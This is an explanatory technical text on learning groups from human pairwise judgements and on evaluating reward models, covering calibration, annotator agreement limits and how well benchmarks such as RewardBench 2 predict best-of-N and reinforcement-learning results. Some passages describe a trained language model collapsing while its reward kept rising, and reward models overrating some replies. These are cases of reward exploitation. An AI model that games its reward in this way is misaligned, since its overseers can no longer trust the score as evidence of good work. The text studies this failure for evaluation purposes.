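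Random pairs rarely form triangles. Ten thousand of them among 10,000 photographs contain about one, so a project has to collect judgements on the third side deliberately. It should also count each annotator's triangles separately. If these are mostly intact but the triangles pooled across annotators are broken, the annotators probably use different standards. Mixed items also break triangles, since a comedy-horror film may match both a pure comedy and a pure horror film that don't match each other. Consistent mistakes may not break any triangles, as when an annotator always mistakes huskies for wolves.

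### Choosing the number of groups

If K is too low, some classes have to share a group. If it is too high, the network may leave spare groups empty or split a class. With five times too many outputs, Goschenhofer and colleagues' plain-loss network scored 82.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 90% at the right K. On photographs in 20 classes, it scored 39.4% instead of about 52%. Hsu and colleagues, however, lost only three points in their test when K was far too high.

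You can train with several values of K and compare the held-out log loss, but the loss on random pairs is not very sensitive to a single split. If a network divides one of ten equal classes in half, only about five of 1,000 random pairs fall across the split. Asking people about the learned groups directly is more efficient. You can show them typical items from two groups and ask whether the items belong together. If nearly all the answers are "yes", you can merge the groups. Asking about pairs within each group helps find groups that need splitting.

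A model's stability can be checked without collecting more answers by training it several times from different random weights and comparing the groupings with ARI. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) bases a criterion for choosing K on this general idea. Stable groups can still be wrong, because every run is trained on the same answers, including any mistaken ones.

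### Common symptoms

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Loss stuck near 0.325 with ten equal groups and random pairs | Memberships are still uniform, where the gradient vanishes | Start from pretrained features or less even outputs; check that answers match the right pairs |
| Loss on "no" pairs never falls below 0.69 | The code applies a logistic function to the inner product | Use the version of the loss that expects a probability |
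| Loss becomes infinite | A probability has rounded to 0 or 1 | Calculate with logarithms, or clamp |
| Empty groups, with all classes still separate | K is too high | Drop the empty groups |
| Several classes merged into one group | K is too low, "yes" answers dominate, or few pairs compare those classes | Raise K or add "no" pairs between the classes |
| One class split across groups | K is too high, or few "yes" answers link its parts | Ask about pairs across the split, then merge |
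| Good training fit, poor held-out fit | The network has memorised a few "yes" answers, including wrong ones | Stop earlier, add matching pairs, or use predicted answers for unlabelled pairs |
| Good groups, but held-out log loss above 0.325 | Overconfident probabilities | Soften the outputs using a separate set of pairs |
| Good held-out fit, but groups don't match the intended classes | Annotators used another criterion or share a confusion | Rewrite the question and collect new answers |

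The 0.325 applies only to random pairs. If half the answers are "yes", uniform memberships over ten groups give a loss of 1.20. To discourage merged groups, Zhang and colleagues also offer a penalty, the sum of the squared differences between each group's share and 1/K. It pushes groups towards equal sizes, so it suits only data whose classes are about equal in size. Each batch must also be large enough to estimate the shares.

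### Accuracy and calibration of reward models

The basic test of a reward model is how often it scores the preferred reply higher in held-out preference comparisons. Guessing gives 50%, so this accuracy is easier to interpret than accuracy on similarity pairs. The test prompts should not appear in the training data.

Annotator agreement again limits accuracy, but the error rate varies from pair to pair because some replies are almost equally good. If two random annotators agree with probability *a*, the best possible accuracy lies between *a* and (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2. For 75% agreement, the range is 75% to about 85%. Accuracy can reach the top of this range if all comparisons are equally difficult, but only the bottom if annotators are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest. A model with 74% accuracy may therefore already be close to the best possible on such data.

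A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often replies actually win. Among comparisons where it gives the first reply an 80% chance of winning, that reply should win about 80% of the time. One can check this by sorting held-out comparisons into bands by predicted probability and comparing each band's average prediction with the first reply's actual share of wins. If the model is overconfident, dividing all its score gaps by a constant greater than 1 can help without changing any ranking. Calibration alone isn't enough, since a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated when the order of the replies is random. Calibration also matters less when the model only has to pick the best reply. For that use, Sun and colleagues require only that the model put the replies in the right order.

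### What reward-model benchmarks predict

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct reply out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Its 1,865 prompts cover areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Prompts in a separate set, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow", have several right answers. Here a model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right answers. This checks the size of score gaps, but not whether the probabilities are calibrated.

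A reward model's score on the benchmark is a good predictor of its performance in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N replies and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with 16 replies per prompt and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and average performance on seven tasks. A reward model with a high score can still pick bad replies when N is large. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that more replies give more chances to find one that the reward model overrates by mistake.

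Benchmark scores are much less useful for predicting how well a reward model will work in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they were built on a different base model from the language model being trained. The researchers recommend copying the training recipe of a top reward model rather than using the model itself.

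The link is weak partly because benchmarks use replies from other language models. In an experiment for *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a reward model trained only on such replies correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs from other models, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the language model it was going to train. Another, trained only on that language model's replies, scored 63.0% on the first kind of pair and 66.0% on the second. Reward models that, like the first, were much more accurate on other models' replies gave poor results when used for training. The researchers used a stronger reward model in place of human judgement, as many such studies do.

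Two reward models with almost the same benchmark scores can also have opposite effects on the language models trained with them. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out a judgement before choosing a reply. They scored 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2 and differed by less than a point on two other benchmarks. A language model trained with the first kept improving, while one trained with the second collapsed, even though its reward kept rising. On RewardBench 2, the second reward model's reason didn't match the reference explanation in 36.7% of its correct choices, against 20.1% for the first. This suggests that the reasons matter, but the comparison covers only two reward models, and another AI model wrote and checked the explanations.

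Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, tried to improve the accuracy measure. They prove that a language model can get stuck on mediocre replies it already writes often, so wrongly giving those replies a low score can speed up learning. Their measure does not penalise a wrong ranking if the rejected replies all score below the language model's current average, since training is unlikely to favour them. Across 13 reward models and four language models, it usually predicted the gain from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

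Benchmarks for individual users' preferences face the same difficulty. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its scores and results after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks. A team can use these scores to discard weak reward models, then test the rest on replies from its own language model and run a short training trial with each. People, or a judge unrelated to the reward models, should compare the results, because reward can rise while a model collapses, as it did in Lai and colleagues' experiment.
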